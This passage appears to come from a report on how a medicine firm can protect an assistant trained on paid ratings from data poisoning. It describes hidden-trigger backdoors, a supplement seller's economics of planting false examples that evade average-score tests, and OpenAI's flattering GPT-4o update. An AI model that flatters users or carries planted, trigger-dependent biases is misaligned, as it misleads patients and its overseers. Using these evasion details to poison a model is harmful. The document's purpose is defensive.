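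Much of this disagreement probably comes from differences in how much the attacker wants to change. Making a model obey every harmful request is harder than biasing its answers on one subject, which is all the supplement seller needs to do. The medicine firm should assume that a few hundred examples could be enough, even if it has a lot of other data.

Adding clean data can even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, trained only on these lists, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, the copy answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

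They explain this with a simple formula for how much of the hidden behaviour a model learns:

share learned = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × n)).

Here p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q measures how alike the two kinds are, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c describe how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the name, respectively. If every example contains both the number task and the name Michael, the data doesn't show which of them goes with German, and training links German to the task more easily. Clean examples of the same task rule out that link. With the researchers' illustrative values of 50 for a and 1,500 for c, 5,000 poisoned examples alone teach 3% of the behaviour. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises this to 76%. With the same clean examples but only 100 poisoned ones, it would be 6%.

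The researchers chose those constants to show the general shape, so the close match with 72% isn't strong evidence for the formula. They also found the effect mainly in two small language models. Still, the effect is a good reason for an operator not to approve a batch of data just because a model trained on that batch alone behaves well.

### Why average scores don't reveal it

Poisoning barely changed scores on general tests in these experiments. In the feedback study, scores on a short test of general knowledge stayed at around 60% while the model learned to treat the made-up animal as real. Hu and colleagues' largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on standard tests, compared with 58.3% for a clean model.

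Poisoning is a serious problem for an operator that pays by loss reduction. Suppose a company sells the medicine firm a large batch of good examples, which lowers the assistant's loss from 0.20 to 0.17. At $10,000 per unit of loss, the firm owes $300. But the company also included 200 false examples that promote a supplement. One question in 5,000 is about that supplement, and the assistant now gets all of them wrong.

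| | Honest batch | Batch with the falsehood |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss afterwards | 0.1700 | 0.1702 |
| Average payment | $300 | $298 |
| Gain from extra sales | $0 | $50,000 |

The falsehood costs the company $2 on average. A test of 1,000 questions has an 82% chance of containing none about the supplement, and then the company loses nothing. If the poisoning worked on only 16% of the relevant answers, and sales rose in proportion, the company would give up 32 cents to gain $8,000.

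Raising the price per unit of loss doesn't help. The firm would have to pay $250 million per unit to make the $50,000 falsehood unprofitable, and the honest part of the batch would then cost $7.5 million. A full deposit doesn't help either, because it covers only the damage that the test measures.

*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) offers one reason why small amounts of poison hardly affect an average. It proves that, under fairly smooth conditions, the average damage grows with the square of the poisoned share, so a tenth of the poison does a hundredth of the damage. In the paper's training runs, the damage grew with a different power of that share, and those runs corrupted larger amounts of text without targeting any particular claim. The seller's advantage in the example doesn't depend on the exact power, because it comes from how rarely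 people ask about the supplement.

### When honest ratings mislead the model

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users, a problem that arose without any attacker. OpenAI trains its models on several weighted signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. It believes that the update's changes, including a new signal from users' votes, together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

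OpenAI's pre-launch checks did not include a test for flattery. The company also judged its trial with a small group of users partly by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, the same kind of evidence that had helped cause the problem. People who enjoy flattery will approve of it in a trial as well as in training. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blames the problem on too much attention to short-term feedback and promises to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

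OpenAI couldn't say how much of the flattery came from the votes. Still, the case shows what a scheme that checks only for cheating can miss. Patients might honestly prefer an assistant that agrees they need antibiotics for a cold, and an audit of their honesty would find nothing wrong. The medicine firm should therefore ask separately whether an answer is correct and whether it is pleasant to read. Pharmacists can answer the first question. For the second, the firm can use patients' ratings but give them limited weight.

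### Paying for a report without training on it

The safest way to use a paid correction is to keep its text out of the training data. The firm can pay a pharmacist $100 for reporting a wrong dose, then have its own expert look up the dose and either fix the reference text or write a new training example. The pharmacist's own text never reaches the model, so the model can't learn a pattern hidden in it.

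This defence rests more on logic than on experiments. The closest evidence is about training in which a program checks the answers, for instance by running code. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that such training uses no outside ratings, so an attacker has none to corrupt.

A contributor can still influence which errors the firm fixes. The supplement seller could report only real mistakes that make a rival's product look better, and fixing them would make the assistant more accurate but also more favourable to the seller. The method also costs $40 of an expert's time per report, which is reasonable for a report of a wrong dose but not for each of the 50,000 ratings the firm buys to train on.

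### Limiting each person's influence

The firm can limit how many ratings any one person contributes. The limit should be a fixed number, because a percentage would let each person contribute more as the dataset grows. In a set of 100,000 ratings, a 1% limit would let one person supply 1,000, five times as many as the attacker used to promote the made-up animal.

The limit on ratings should also apply to each subject separately. If nobody could rate more than five pairs about the same product, someone who wanted 200 poisoned ratings would need 40 accounts. Renting them at $50 each would cost $2,000, which would stop a person with a grudge but not a seller with $50,000 at stake.

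The support for influence limits is mostly theoretical. Resnick and Sami, in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, propose restricting each rater's influence on a recommendation system and adjusting the restriction over time. According to a summary by IGERT, an American research training programme, any such system that resists n fake raters must, in the worst case, discard an amount of information from each honest rater that grows with the logarithm of n. Preparing for 100 fake raters instead of ten would roughly double the loss.

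The firm should also count each person's choice between two answers once, and not ask how strongly they prefer it. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that if raters can misreport only which answer they prefer, and not how strongly, preference tuning approaches a voting rule that gives nobody a reason to lie. This complements the result of Kleine Buening and colleagues, in which raters gain by exaggerating. Neither result covers the case where one seller rates answers from 40 accounts.

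Some tuning methods are also designed to tolerate wrong ratings. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) lists existing methods for fixed sets of ratings. Most of these assume that mistakes are random, but a seller's ratings are all wrong in the same direction.

### Holding new data and testing the claims it affects

If the firm waits a month before training on new data, it has time to look for accounts that favour the same product. It can then train a trial copy of the assistant. Clarke and colleagues' results imply that it should train the copy on the new data mixed with the rest of the training data, since a batch that looks harmless alone may be harmful when mixed.

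General test scores won't reveal much about the new version of the model, so the firm has to test it on specific claims. A program could list the products and treatments that the new data mention unusually often. An expert would decide the right answer for each one, and the firm would put the same question to the old and new versions in 30 different wordings. If the new version wrongly recommended a supplement 16% of the time, the firm would have a 99% chance of seeing the error at least once. Each expert answer costs $40, however many wordings the firm uses.

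OpenAI drew a similar lesson from GPT-4o. It added tests for flattery to its pre-launch checks and said it would block a launch over bad behaviour even when user trials looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early.

Targeted tests can catch plain falsehoods but not behaviour that depends on a secret phrase, because the firm won't know which phrase to test. The firm can make such phrases harder to plant by removing names, templates and other wording that distinguishes one contributor's examples from everyone else's. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from all their examples, the German answers disappeared in all nine versions of the experiment they tried. They haven't tested this kind of cleaning against someone trying to get around it, and a contributor could hide the signal in something less obvious than a name.

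### Keeping records so that bad data can come out

The firm should remove identifying wording from the text but record separately who supplied each example, when, and which versions of the assistant trained on it. With these records, the firm can work backwards from a bad answer. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) describes a method for tracing a harmful answer to the training examples behind it. The researchers hid 250 harmful examples among 4,750 clean ones, and nearly all the examples the method picked out were harmful. False claims about a supplement may be harder to separate from honest examples on the same subject, and the firm can't use the method until someone notices a bad answer.

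Removing the effect of poisoned corrections from a model is harder than finding them. Researchers have developed "unlearning" methods, which try to remove the effect of particular examples without retraining the model. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk et al., 2025) concludes that these methods are not yet "ready for prime time" and have little advantage over retraining.

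Retraining works only if the firm finds enough of the poisoned data. *Potion* (2024), which studied image classifiers, explains that any poisoned examples left in the data can teach the retrained model the same behaviour. In other experiments, removing 80% of the manipulated data before retraining wasn't enough. If the firm found 160 of the seller's 200 ratings, 40 would remain, four times the number that biased a narrow task in *PoisonForge*. The firm should therefore remove everything that the contributor and any linked accounts supplied, even though most of it is probably honest work.

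The firm needs an older version of the assistant to fall back on until it has retrained the current one. OpenAI had one for GPT-4o. It first changed the model's standing instructions to reduce its flattery, then restored the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

### Delaying part of the payment

The main argument for holding back some pay for longer than an audit takes is that some faults appear only after the public starts using a model. OpenAI, for example, realised how flattering its update was only after two days of general use. This evidence is indirect, since OpenAI's users weren't being paid.

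Suppose the firm holds back $300 of each pharmacist's pay for three months and catches 80% of poisoning attempts before they do any harm. A seller who uses one account expects to lose $240 of held pay. If an attempt always works when it isn't caught, the seller also expects to gain 20% of $50,000, or $10,000, so delaying the pay would not deter the seller.

Poisoning the model loses the seller money, on average, if the firm also limits each person to five ratings per product and counts a person's ratings only once it is holding the full $300 of their pay. The seller then needs 40 accounts, and the firm holds $12,000 of their pay. If the firm can trace the poison to all 40, the seller expects to lose $9,600 of that pay and spends another $2,000 renting the accounts. The total is $11,600, for the same expected gain of $10,000.

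Holding back $300 for three months is a burden on honest pharmacists, some of whom can't wait that long for the money. The firm should tell them about the delay before they start, and keep the money only if it finds a pattern of false ratings.
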